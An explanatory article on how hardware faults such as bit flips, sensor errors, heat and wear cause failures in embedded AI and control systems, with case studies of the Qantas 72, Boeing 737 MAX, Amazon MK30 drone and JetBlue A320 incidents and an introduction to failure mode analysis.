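# Hardware damage and unhandled system faults as a cause of AI failure

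## How a hardware fault becomes an AI failure

A deployed artificial intelligence (AI) system consists of a model and the hardware and software around it. The model is usually a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions whose constants, called weights, engineers set by training on examples. The other parts include a sensor, cables, memory, a processor, ordinary software, and a motor, brake or pump. Any of these can break, or malfunction for a millisecond, while the model stays exactly as its makers tested it. The system may then do the wrong thing, and a more accurate model would not necessarily have helped.

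This matters most in embedded AI, meaning models that run inside vehicles, drones, robots and medical devices. The hardware has to cope with heat, dirt and vibration with limited power, and its output controls physical movement.

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguished between faults, errors and failures long before neural networks were common. A *fault* is a defect or disturbance in a part, such as a cracked lens or a flipped memory bit. An *error* is a wrong value or state that the fault produces inside the system. A *failure* occurs when the system as a whole no longer does what it should. These terms follow Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), whose *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* traces the effort to agree on them to a joint committee of 1980. They define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error because investigators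 can observe a failure and sometimes recover the error from a log, but usually have to infer the fault.

Suppose a small delivery vehicle detects pedestrians with a camera and a neural network of 25 million weights, each stored as an 8-bit integer. The weights take up 25 megabytes, or 200 million bits, and one of those bits flips. The flipped bit is a fault, which stays dormant until the processor uses the weight. The fault then becomes active and makes a multiplication produce the wrong result, which is an error. Later layers of the network combine this result with thousands of others. A failure occurs if the final score for "pedestrian" drops below the braking threshold and the vehicle drives on towards someone.

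A hardware error often disappears before it causes a failure, which engineers call masking. Avižienis and colleagues give two reasons for this. The system may contain redundancy, sometimes unintended, since it is hard to build a system with none. Or the program may not need the wrong value, or may overwrite it before using it. A flipped bit in one camera image is gone when the next image arrives, about 33 milliseconds later at 30 frames a second, but a flipped bit in a weight can distort the processing of every image until the software reloads the weights, even if the disturbance that caused it lasted only an instant.

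### From the lens to the brake

When an error crosses the boundary of one part, that part has failed, and its failure is a fault for the part that depends on it. The same event can therefore be called a failure or a fault, depending on the point of view. A camera maker counts a frozen image as a failure, while the vehicle's engineer counts it as a component fault. The table traces the delivery vehicle example from start to finish.

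| Part | Example of what goes wrong | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A stone cracks the lens | A correctly formatted image with a smeared patch |
| Data link | A connector works loose | Images that are missing, late, repeated or out of order |
| Memory | A bit flips in a weight | The same wrong constant for every image |
| Processor | A signal settles too late | A wrong sum |
| Driver software (the code that operates a device) | A bug releases a buffer too early | An old image in place of the new one |
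| Model | Wrong values arrive from any part above | A high score for "road clear" |
| Controller (the software that turns scores into commands) | The wrong score arrives | A command to hold speed |
| Actuator | A brake valve sticks | Less braking than the controller commanded |

In most rows the output still has the right size and type, so a check of the format alone would pass it.

Power, clock and cooling do not have a row of their own because every row depends on them. A digital circuit needs its signals to settle before each tick of the clock. If the supply voltage sags, or the chip is hot or old, signals slow down and the circuit captures a value before it is correct. A blocked fan can therefore cause arithmetic errors by letting the chip overheat. *The Quest for Reliable AI Accelerators* (2026) attributes such timing errors in AI chips to variations in manufacturing, voltage, temperature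 and age.

A correct result can also be useless if it comes at the wrong time. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish content failures, where the information is wrong, from timing failures, where it comes too early or too late. If a vehicle correctly detects a pedestrian only after it has passed the last point for braking, that is a timing failure. When both content and timing are wrong, the part has either halted or become erratic.

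### Classes of fault

Faults differ in how long they last. A transient fault vanishes by itself. An intermittent fault comes and goes, like a cracked solder joint that opens whenever the board warms up. A permanent fault stays until repair. The distinction has practical consequences: repeating a calculation can expose a transient fault, but on a permanently defective circuit it may only repeat the mistake. The same three classes appear in ISO's *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020), a technical report better known by its number, ISO/IEC TR 24028:2020. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is an identical national edition. (Avižienis and colleagues use "intermittent" more broadly, for transient physical faults together with software bugs that are hard to reproduce.)

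Hardware-related failures can also be classified by cause. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (Steimers and Schneider, 2022), a paper from the occupational safety institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, divides them into random, common-cause and systematic failures.

Random failures occur in a particular device at an unpredictable moment. Examples are short circuits, broken conductor paths, drifting clocks and inputs stuck at one value.

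A common-cause failure occurs when one event disables several supposedly independent parts, as when a dip in a shared power supply shuts down both the main computer and its backup. AI can contribute to such failures because the power a computation draws may vary with the data. Steimers and Schneider nevertheless see no fundamental difference between AI hardware and conventional hardware in this respect, and they refer designers to the lists in the safety standards IEC 61508-2 and ISO 26262-11.

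Systematic failures come from design flaws, which every copy of the product shares. Parallel processors are prone to systematic failures that are hard to diagnose, such as race conditions, where the result depends on which of two operations finishes first, and deadlocks, where two processes wait for each other forever. A "heisenbug" disappears when an engineer attaches a debugging tool, because the tool changes the timing that produced the bug.

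A random fault can also become a systematic one. Steimers and Schneider point out that the hardware used for training matters as much as the hardware in the field. If a fault during training corrupts the saved weights, every vehicle in the fleet receives the same corrupted copy.

### Soft errors

The flipped bit in the example is a soft error, an unwanted temporary change in a memory cell or logic circuit that leaves the circuit undamaged. The cell works as before once the correct value is written back.

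A memory cell holds a bit as a small electric charge or voltage state, and a large enough disturbance changes the bit. Traces of radioactive material in a chip's packaging emit charged alpha particles that disturb the silicon directly. Cosmic rays produce showers of neutrons in the atmosphere. Neutrons have no charge, but a neutron that reacts with an atomic nucleus in the chip can release charged particles. In the lower atmosphere, the number of these neutrons roughly doubles with each kilometre of altitude. Electromagnetic noise, crosstalk between neighbouring conductors and clock glitches can also change stored bits.

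Small devices are particularly vulnerable to bit flips. Lower voltage saves power but reduces the charge that a disturbance must overcome to flip a bit. *AFarePart* (2025), a study of neural networks on low-power chips, notes that embedded systems often combine aggressive voltage reduction with less error-correction circuitry.

The effect of a soft error depends heavily on the software. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 pitched down in cruise for about four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, reports that 22 people had minor injuries and that Airbus found a recent software release for one of the flight-control computers susceptible to single-event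 upsets, the aviation term for soft errors caused by a single particle. The American investigation was still open when he wrote, so a particle strike remains only a suspected cause. But neutrons had been hitting these computers before that release, and Airbus identified the software as the new factor.

The background rate also varies. SIDC, a Belgian space-weather centre, cites an estimate of around 60 upsets per hour per gigabyte of aircraft memory at the peak of a solar storm in November 2025. That storm came after the JetBlue incident, so it was not the cause. At that rate, the example network's 25 megabytes would have about 1.5 flips an hour. This is an extreme case, at cruising altitude during a storm, and does not indicate the rate for a vehicle on the ground.

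### Plausible wrong values

Clause 8.10 of ISO/IEC TR 24028 distinguishes hardware faults that stop a unit from those that leave it producing "reasonable looking but incorrect" outputs. It calls the second kind "far more insidious".

Wrong output is harder to detect than missing output. If a camera dies and sends nothing, a simple timer can detect the gap and trigger an emergency stop. If the camera instead keeps repeating its last good image, the frames still arrive at the right size and rate, so the timer doesn't detect the fault. The rest of the system then works correctly on an outdated image, and the first sign of trouble may be a collision. Avižienis and colleagues call this an unsignaled failure. When the wrong result comes from a computation or a memory, engineers call it silent data corruption.

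Neural networks make the problem worse. *Robust AI*, a chapter in the MLSysBook textbook, contrasts ordinary software, which often crashes or reports an error, with machine learning, which often fails silently. The difference is one of degree, since a spreadsheet can also return a wrong total without reporting an error. But conventional code contains many operations that fail when given an absurd value, while a typical image classifier turns almost any array of numbers into a score. A wrong "no pedestrian" result is hard to notice because the same answer is correct for most of the images the vehicle records.

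Clause 8.10 equates the insidious faults with soft errors, which is too narrow, because how long a fault lasts is a poor guide to whether anyone will notice it. A scratched lens or a memory cell stuck at 1 is a permanent fault, yet it can yield plausible values for months. A soft error in the address of the next instruction, though transient, may crash the computer at once.

### Why designers leave these faults out

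Developers train a model on one working machine and test it on another, usually with images from intact cameras. The resulting accuracy figure applies only when the hardware works, but developers rarely state this condition alongside it. A fault that never occurs in the test cannot lower the score, so the score gives developers no reason to write code to handle it.

The code then depends on the same assumption. A function that multiplies two matrices does not normally check the product, and a program that reads an image does not normally check whether it is the same as the last one. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence, and they measure one system's trust in another by how far the first lacks any means of tolerating the second's failures. They add that such trust can be "unthinking". By that measure, software without a check on its camera trusts the camera completely,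 whether or not its designers ever discussed the matter.

Moving a trained model to the device it will run on adds errors. Engineers shrink the network by storing its weights with fewer bits or by pruning (deleting) some of them, and clause 8.10 lists this transformation as an additional source of error. Steimers and Schneider note that many AI frameworks use Python, whereas the control program of an embedded device is usually in C or C++, and the converted code may not fit the way a small chip manages its memory. Strictly speaking, the accuracy measured on the workstation is that of a different program from the one running on the device.

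Even studies of reliability exclude some kinds of fault. *RAPID-DNN* (2026), which splits a network across several small accelerators so that it withstands transient faults, assumes that the compiler, the runtime software and the communication between devices can be trusted, and it leaves out permanent faults. AFarePart also excludes permanent defects. These choices are reasonable for a single study, but a designer who relied only on such studies would learn nothing about a loose connector or a faulty driver.

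Some protection is left out deliberately because it uses power, chip area or time. *The Quest for Reliable AI Accelerators* argues that classical methods either scale badly to large accelerators or trigger frequent recoveries that the application does not need.

### More exposure against more masking

Steimers and Schneider give reasons why running a neural network could make a given piece of hardware either more or less dangerous. AI models move far more data and do far more arithmetic than conventional software, which may raise the probability that a fault turns into a failure. They also cite reports that redundancy inside the models suppresses some soft errors, but add that the size of this effect is difficult to predict reliably.

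The two claims are compatible, because they concern different factors in one product. For bit flips in memory, roughly:

failures per hour = exposed bits × flips per bit per hour × (1 − masked share)

More data raises the first factor, while redundancy lowers the last. If a conventional control program occupies 2.5 megabytes and masks half of all flips, the example network, at 25 megabytes, exposes ten times as many bits and would have to mask 95 per cent of flips to let through no more than the control program does. The network's actual masked share may be higher or lower, and is hard to determine because it depends on the network, the chip and where the flip lands. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) still describes the spread of faults through accelerator hardware as often not well understood.

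The redundancy plausibly helps when one of many weights or intermediate values is slightly off, but it is hard to see how it would help when the fault hits an address calculation, a program counter or the scheduler that distributes work across a graphics processor (GPU). Steimers and Schneider consider a scheduler error more critical on a GPU than on an ordinary processor. They conclude that AI currently seems to need hardware as reliable as conventional systems do. This evidence does not justify buying cheaper memory on the assumption that the network will tolerate the errors.

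Steimers and Schneider added hardware to their list of sources of risk in AI systems only after a final test against recent fatal accidents. They had drawn up the list from the research literature and compared it with work on quality assurance and certification, and with current drafts from a working group of SC 42, the international standards committee for AI. The technical list looked complete at that point. They then asked whether a risk assessment based on it would have had to address the deficiencies that investigators found after the accidents. It would have had to address most of them, but some of the accidents stemmed from hardware weaknesses, which the list did not cover. They placed hardware among the sources that affect a system's reliability and robustness, along with the complexity of the task, explainability, security and technological maturity.

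They give no count of those accidents, so the finding cannot show how common the problem is. Their section on hardware also does not independently confirm clause 8.10, because the two texts share whole phrases, including the list of ways a message can go wrong. SC 42 had published that clause two years earlier, but the authors still missed its warning in a careful survey of research on trustworthy AI and found it only when they looked at the accidents.

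## Accidents traced from the broken part to the wrong action

Steimers and Schneider do not describe the accidents that changed their list. Public documents on four other cases are detailed enough to trace a fault from the part towards the wrong action, though not always all the way. The cases involve a Qantas airliner in 2008, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019, two Amazon delivery drones in 2024 and a JetBlue airliner in 2025. The airliners ran conventional control software, in which engineers write every rule by hand, and nothing published shows that a learned model caused the drone crashes. The cases are therefore evidence of how designers treat wrong values that look plausible, but they provide little evidence of how a neural network would respond to such values.

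### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth pitched nose-down twice at 37,000 feet without a command from its pilots. The first time, almost everyone who was not strapped in was thrown against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, reconstructs the event to within fractions of a second.

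One of three air data inertial reference units malfunctioned. These units supply other computers with quantities such as airspeed, altitude and attitude, sending each value in a 32-bit word with a label that identifies the quantity. Two minutes before the first pitch-down, the processor in unit 1 began to put some values under the wrong labels. The unit's air data was still correct most of the time, but the unit repeatedly sent wrong values that lasted less than a second and marked them as valid. Its self-test checked the range of each value before the labels were attached, and most of the wrong values were within the permitted range anyway.

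The dangerous quantity was the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If it grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the A330's flight control computers push the nose down when the angle gets close to the point of stall.

For most quantities, these computers used the middle one of the three readings, which a single faulty unit cannot move far. Angle of attack was an exception because sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right, where the airflow can make both read wrong at once. During a test flight in December 1991, the computers followed two wrong sensors on one side over the correct one on the other. Airbus then changed the rule so that the computers averaged sensors 1 and 2, and used all three only to detect a deviation. If sensor 1 or 2 strayed too far from the middle reading, the computers held the last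 good value for 1.2 seconds, the longest that Airbus thought the aircraft could rely on an old value while manoeuvring. They then accepted the next average without comparing the sensors again, so that there was always a fresh reading between one hold and the next. A separate check rejected a unit for the rest of the flight if its reading stayed wrong for more than one second.

The software relied on any error being over, or the unit being rejected, by the time the hold ended. It could handle a single spike, which was over after 1.2 seconds, and a permanent fault, which the one-second check caught. It failed when a short spike started the hold and a second spike was present as the hold ended. Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in a simulator by varying the length of the second spike until the movement of the elevators, the tail surfaces that control pitch, matched the flight recorder data.

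| Time from the start of the first spike | Reading from unit 1 | Angle of attack that the computers used |
|---|---|---|
| Before | About 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 s | First spike begins | 2.3°, held from memory |
| Less than 1 s | First spike ends, too early for the unit to be rejected | 2.3°, still held |
| 1.2 s | Second spike, 50.6° | 26°, the average of 50.6° and 2.3° |
| About 1.6 s | Second spike ends | Falls gradually from 26° |
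| About 3 s | Correct | Low enough for the nose-down command to end |

When the computers' average angle of attack reached 26 degrees, two protective functions activated together. The stall protection moved the elevators by 4 degrees, and the function that counters pitch-up at high speed added 6 degrees. For about 1.8 seconds the captain's stick had no effect. The aircraft reached 8.4 degrees nose-down and lost 690 feet before he returned it to its cruising height. A spike of more than about 58 degrees would have done less harm, because the computers switch off the stall protection above an average of 30 degrees, which would have left only the 6-degree command.

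The aircraft had three of these flight control computers, each with one channel to issue commands and another to monitor them. This redundancy could not stop the error because every channel applied the same rule to the same data. The redundancy also produced misleading messages. The two channels of computer 1 read the data at slightly different moments and briefly calculated different target positions for the elevators, so the system reported a fault in computer 1. A fault message for computer 3 followed. The crew also received a message about the inertial half of unit 1, but none about the air-data half, which was sending the spikes. They were still working through the messages when the second, milder pitch-down came, 2 minutes and 41 seconds after the first.

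The ATSB mentions several checks that would have prevented the accident or made it less severe: a limit on how fast each sensor's reading may change, a range check on the inputs, and a comparison between angle of attack and the aircraft's pitch. Airbus added none of them because it had seen no need for them in its safety assessment. It had identified the risk of a pitch-down that the crew could not counteract, but had found only one way it could happen, which was for two units to give wrong data at the same time. The probability of that was below one in a billion per flight hour. Airbus knew that spikes occurred on many flights but expected very few on any one flight, and the unit manufacturer's analysis of possible failures did not include repeated spikes. The ATSB thinks engineers could probably have found the flaw by systematically working through every type of input in every mode of the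 algorithm, especially at the transitions between modes.

The accident was nevertheless within the certification limits. It was the only one of its kind in over 28 million flight hours, or about 3.6 per 100 million hours, and the guidance for a "hazardous" event allowed between one in ten million and one in a billion. Airbus's own target was the stricter figure of one in a billion. The observed rate is about 36 times that, although one event is too few to measure a rate precisely.

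Airbus gave crews a procedure for the fault, then redesigned the algorithm. The unit's manufacturer modified the unit's self-test to detect more errors of this kind. Nobody found out what triggered the fault. After a restart the unit worked normally, and it passed extensive tests. The ATSB judged a software bug, heat, vibration and electromagnetic interference all unlikely, including interference from a naval transmitter near the flight path. It could neither confirm nor exclude a particle strike. The unit's processor module had no error correction for its memory, but the manufacturer added error correction to later units.

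### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Qantas computers had a flaw in how they combined three readings, whereas the function that caused two Boeing 737 MAX crashes used only one reading. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

The function was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which Boeing had added to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s at high angles of attack. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the large horizontal surface at the tail, when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the angle of attack was high. It read only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors on each flight.

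According to the 2019 final report of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, the left sensor on the Lion Air aircraft read 21 degrees too high. A repair workshop had calibrated it wrongly, and mechanics had fitted it the day before the crash. On the Ethiopian aircraft, the left reading jumped to about 75 degrees shortly after take-off while the right stayed near 15. Ethiopia's 2022 final report attributes the jump to an electrical fault, while the United States National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) holds that an object, most likely a bird, had broken off the sensor's vane.

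MCAS acted on the sensor's high angle-of-attack readings as if they were correct. Unlike the Qantas spikes, these errors lasted for the rest of the flight, and no rule rejected the sensor. A pilot could interrupt MCAS by trimming the nose up with a switch on the control column, but it started again five seconds after the pilot released the switch. On the Lion Air flight this happened more than 20 times. Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, so nose-down trim built up whenever the pilots did not fully reverse the previous activation.

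The system did not compare the faulty sensor's reading with that of the second sensor, which was already on the aircraft and working. Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to warn its pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but a software mistake left the warning active only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not bought. Boeing's safety analysis relied instead on the pilots to recognise an unwanted activation and counter it within seconds, an assumption that the Indonesian investigators found to be wrong. The evening before the accident, a crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft. They switched off the electric stabiliser trim and landed safely, and the aircraft went back into service.

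The United States Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020 with new software. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once for each rise in the angle of attack, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can overcome by pulling on the column. The sensor errors in the two accidents were about 21 and 60 degrees, so the comparison alone would have kept MCAS off in both. The comparison required no new hardware, and it works without identifying why a sensor is wrong.

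### Amazon's MK30 drones

Two Amazon MK30 drones fell at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, on 16 December 2024. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg article, reports that the first drone dropped its package at a dummy house, flew back to the landing pad and, at 217 feet (66 metres), cut the power to all six propellers. Four minutes later, the second drone did the same at 183 feet. A fall from 66 metres takes about four seconds, so the command was practically irreversible.

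The wrong value came from the lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Its readings indicated that the drone was on the ground, so the software stopped the propellers, as it should after a landing. DroneDJ (2025) reports that a software change had made the lidar more sensitive, so that it gave false readings in rain. The sensor itself may not have been damaged. Every drone with the new software had this systematic fault, which explains how two of them could fail within minutes of each other.

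RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces an NTSB entry for one of the two crashes. The entry gives the probable cause as an "improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power, and mentions neither lidar nor rain. The update and the false altitude are well supported, but the role of rain is uncertain. Bloomberg cited NTSB documents for the rain, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says that, according to the NTSB's final report, there was no rain in the area that day. The NTSB entry lists the weather as good enough to fly by sight, which does not settle the matter because light rain can leave visibility good.

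Bloomberg's sources also pointed to a check that the MK30 lacked. The previous model, the MK27, had two metal prongs under its body that pushed in when the drone touched the ground. One person familiar with the design told Bloomberg that the software confirmed a landing only if two of the three sensors (the lidar and the two prongs) agreed. Amazon left the prongs off the MK30, possibly because the new model drops packages from about 13 feet, whereas the MK27 was meant to land in customers' gardens.

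Amazon called this account misleading. Its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, said it was "irresponsible" to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident, and that Amazon had found other ways to replicate the removed sensors. Her objection has some force, because the description of the MK27 comes from an anonymous source and nobody has published the landing logic of the MK30. But if the description is accurate, two prongs that had not moved would have overridden one lidar, and the old logic would have kept the propellers running. Amazon later said it now uses several sensor inputs so that a wrong lidar reading can no longer cause an accident, which suggests that one wrong reading could do so before.

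Another possible check, which needs no extra sensor, is to compare each height reading with earlier ones. A drone that was 66 metres up a moment ago cannot have landed, so a sudden drop in measured height should be treated as evidence of a sensor fault. It is unclear from the public documents whether the software made this comparison, or whether the false reading appeared suddenly enough for it to help.

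Amazon paused its drone deliveries in January 2025, mainly, it said, because dust had disturbed the altitude sensors in Arizona. This was a different problem from the one in the December crashes, but it affected the same kind of measurement. Amazon tested its changes on more than 5,000 flights before service resumed, according to FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action*, and the FAA approved them. Amazon has also described two fault tests, one in which software stops a motor in flight and another in which it disables the main flight computer to see whether the backup takes over. Both tests shut a part down, so a different test is needed for the fault in the December crashes, where a part kept sending plausible readings.

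It is unclear whether a learned model played any part. OECD's *Amazon Drone Incident* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the crashes to an "AI malfunction" in a summary labelled as AI-generated. The entry includes the case because the drones are autonomous and rely on sensors and software, which is also true of an ordinary autopilot. The MK30 uses an onboard perception system to look for a clear landing spot in an emergency, but no published account connects that system with the decision to cut the power.

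### The Airbus A320 in October 2025

A JetBlue aircraft briefly descended on 30 October 2025, and regulators acted on a worldwide fleet before anyone had established the cause. The suspected part is the elevator aileron computer, which moves the control surfaces for pitch and roll. About a month after the descent, Airbus said that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls", according to Runway Girl Network's *EASA issues Emergency AD for software fix on A320 Family aircraft*.

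The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responded on 28 November 2025 with an emergency directive, *AD 2025-0268-E* (2025). It required airlines to change version L104 of the computer to version L103+ before an aircraft's next flight, though they could first fly the aircraft without passengers to a place where the work was possible. AeroMorning's *Why Has the ELAC L104 Alert Turned into a Global Recall* puts the number of affected aircraft at over 6,000. The American version, FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), appeared in the Federal Register on 5 January 2026 and likewise required airlines to replace or modify each affected computer.

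The explanation was no firmer by the following summer. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency directive on 22 July 2026, keeps the requirement but also allows some other versions of the computer. It still describes a malfunction of the computer only as a "possible contributing factor", based on a preliminary assessment by Airbus. It does not mention radiation, whereas Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* described the weakness in November 2025 as one that appears when solar radiation is high. The directive's omission is weak evidence against radiation, because a directive tells airlines what to do and need not fully explain the cause, but it means the regulator's order does not depend on the radiation theory.

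The rest of the chain is missing from the public record. Neither directive identifies the wrong value, what the software assumed about it, or the check that should have caught it. EASA explains that it acted without waiting for answers because, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could exceed the aircraft's structural limits. Returning to L103+ should remove the danger if the fault lies in L104, whatever triggers it. If the computer played no part in the event, the replacement would have left the real cause in place.

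### The limits of the accident record

These cases show that a plausible wrong value can pass through software that is working as designed, and the first three also show roughly how, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Aviation is overrepresented because airliners carry flight recorders and independent agencies investigate their accidents, which usually isn't true of warehouse robots or hospital pumps. Visible failures are also easier to count. Passers-by can see robotaxis stranded in traffic, but when a vehicle brakes half a second late and hits nobody, there is no accident to report.

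Even in aviation, most faults do not appear in the accident record. The type of unit that failed on the Qantas flight is known to have produced such data spikes three times in over 128 million operating hours, and only one of those events led to a pitch-down. The first event, in September 2006, involved the same unit on the same aircraft. It set off false stall warnings for half an hour but had no reported effect on the flight path. The crew switched the unit off, technicians realigned and tested it without finding a problem, and it flew for another two years. The ATSB considered this reasonable at the time, because faults in single units are common on modern aircraft and the backups normally cover them.

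No widely known accident report traces a crash or an injury to a hardware fault inside a neural network's computation. Such a report would be hard to write. Suppose the delivery vehicle from the running example hits a pedestrian because a bit in its weights has flipped. Its log would show a low score for "pedestrian", but a network on perfect hardware also misses some pedestrians, and the log would look the same. Investigators could explain the crash as an ordinary mistake by the model and would have no particular reason to look for another cause.

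If investigators did suspect the hardware, they could run the recorded image through a clean copy of the network. A high score for "pedestrian" would then point to a fault in the vehicle's computer. This test requires the exact image the network received, but vehicles seldom have room to store uncompressed video. An uncompressed two-megapixel colour image takes about 6 megabytes, so a single camera at 30 frames a second would fill roughly 650 gigabytes an hour. Compressed video is much smaller, but compression changes the pixel values, which may change a score close to the braking threshold. The investigators would also need the same software version, and calculations that give the same result each time they run.

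Restarting the system erases the flipped bit, because the weights are reloaded from storage. To find it, somebody would have to copy the memory before switching the power off and compare the copy with the original weights. If the fault had instead corrupted a single multiplication, the next image would have overwritten the result and left no trace. Even the Qantas investigators, who had a flight recorder, the faulty unit, two similar events for comparison and help from both manufacturers, could not say after three years what had triggered the fault.

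The lack of a proven case is therefore weak evidence that such accidents do not happen. If there had been 100 of them and each had a 1 per cent chance of leaving proof, the probability of having no proven case would be 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. The 100 and the 1 per cent are invented for illustration, and nobody knows the real numbers. There would also be no proven case if no such accidents had happened, so the record cannot support an estimate in either direction.

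## Listing the faults and estimating how often they occur

Engineers have to start from the parts themselves to estimate how often each will fail, because they can't get failure rates from accident reports. The usual method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which the engineer lists every way each part can fail and works out what each failure would do to the whole device. Steimers and Schneider place FMEA in the hazard-identification step of their risk process for AI, together with fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works back to its possible causes.

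### Building the list

For the delivery vehicle, the engineer first divides the device into parts such as the lens, the connector, the weight memory and the processor. The engineer then writes one row for each way a part can fail, and follows each failure to the point where it affects the neural network, as a wrong input, computation or output.

Each row also gets three scores from 1 to 10. Occurrence (O) is how often the failure happens, and severity (S) is how bad the result would be. Detectability (D), despite its name, is how likely the failure is to go unnoticed. The product of the three is the risk priority number, and the team deals with the highest numbers first.

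In *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024) take this method from radiotherapy and apply it to a hospital AI system. The scores depend on expert judgement, so they advise including several professions in the team. In the first round, the team ignores existing safeguards so that these don't bias the scores.

The scores in this table for the delivery vehicle are invented for illustration.

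| Failure | Likely causes | What reaches the model or its output | O | S | D | O × S × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera sends nothing | Broken connector | No image | 3 | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| Camera repeats its last image | Heat, driver bug | An outdated image | 2 | 9 | 9 | 162 |
| Lens fogs up | Moisture | A blurred image | 5 | 7 | 6 | 210 |
| Connector opens briefly | Vibration | Late or missing images | 4 | 6 | 2 | 48 |
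| Bit flips in working memory | Radiation, low voltage | A wrong weight until the next reload | 4 | 8 | 10 | 320 |
| Stored weights decay | Flash wear, heat | A wrong weight after every restart | 2 | 8 | 9 | 144 |
| Processor halts | Heat, ageing, defect | No output | 3 | 5 | 1 | 15 |
| Processor returns a wrong sum | Heat, ageing, defect | A wrong score | 2 | 8 | 10 | 160 |

The last two rows describe failures of the same chip from the same causes. An engineer who wrote only "processor fails" would have to give both failures one set of scores, and would probably choose it with the halt in mind.

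FMEA considers one failure at a time, so it can miss combinations. In the Qantas case, the analysis of the faulty unit did not include repeated spikes, and the second spike caused the harm. A fault tree helps because it shows which failures must happen together. If the vehicle loses control only when the main computer and the backup both fail, the tree joins those failures with an "and" gate. If the two computers share a power supply, its failure is an alternative cause, so the tree adds it above that gate with an "or" gate.

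A third method in Steimers and Schneider's list, failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA), replaces the occurrence scores with measured or estimated failure rates and records what share of each type of failure the device's own checks detect. The failure rates depend on the conditions the device operates in.

### Heat, vibration, moisture and wear

Heat can expose a defect that causes no errors in a cool chip. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, examined 27 faulty processors from Alibaba's data centres. On six of them, the error rate rose exponentially with temperature. One processor failed a particular test only above 59 °C, well within its permitted range, and days of testing at lower temperatures produced no error. In another, a defective core miscalculated only when neighbouring cores that shared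 its cooler were busy and heated it up. A chip can therefore pass every test in a cool laboratory and still fail at higher temperatures, such as those in a vehicle parked in summer.

Vibration cracks solder joints and loosens connectors. It can also turn a camera slightly on its mount. A one-degree rotation shifts the apparent position of a pedestrian 30 metres away by about half a metre, even though the images stay sharp. Moisture fogs lenses, corrodes contacts and lets current leak between neighbouring conductors. These faults often disappear once the device dries out, which makes them hard for a repair shop to find.

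Transistors also switch more slowly as they age. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this wear from manufacturing defects and notes that designers leave spare voltage and speed to absorb it. The paper also describes early-life failures, in which a weak chip passes its factory tests but starts making errors within weeks or months.

Flash memory, which stores the weights while the power is off, wears out with use. Each cell holds charge behind a thin insulating layer, and every cycle of erasing and rewriting damages that layer until the charge leaks away too soon. The software rarely rewrites the weights, but the vehicle's logs may share the chip, and the chip's controller spreads all writing across all cells to even out the wear. Suppose the chip holds 64 gigabytes and survives 3,000 complete rewrites, or 192 terabytes in total. Logging 10 gigabytes an hour would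 use this up in 19,200 hours, a little over two years of continuous operation. Restarting the vehicle normally repairs a flipped weight by reloading it from flash, but not if the stored copy is also wrong.

Lowering the supply voltage makes stored bits easier to flip. *Scaling Trends and Bias Dependence of SRAM SER* (Narasimham, Montoya and colleagues, 2024) reports that the soft error rate rose exponentially as voltage fell in memory cells made with a 3-nanometre process. A designer who lowers the voltage to extend battery life therefore needs to update the error rate in the FMEA.

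### Altitude and orbit

Engineers usually state soft-error rates for New York City at sea level, where about 13 high-energy neutrons cross each square centimetre every hour. AMD's *SEU and Soft Error Rate Measurements*, for example, gives rates measured in real-time tests at several places and altitudes and then corrected to New York conditions.

To use such a figure elsewhere, an engineer has to reverse the correction. The neutron count roughly doubles with each kilometre, so the neutron-induced part of the rate is about four times as high in a city at 2,000 metres as at sea level. This rule overestimates the rate at airliner altitude, where the real factor is a few hundred rather than the 4,096 that twelve doublings would give at 12 kilometres. The factor also depends on latitude, because the Earth's magnetic field deflects more particles near the equator. The part of the rate caused by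 alpha particles from the packaging does not change with altitude.

*0.1–10 MeV Neutron Soft Error Rate in Accelerator and Atmospheric Environments* (Cecchetto, García Alía and colleagues, 2021) reports that neutrons below 10 million electronvolts can contribute significantly to soft errors in memories with small cells. An estimate of the error rate that counts only higher-energy neutrons may therefore be too low.

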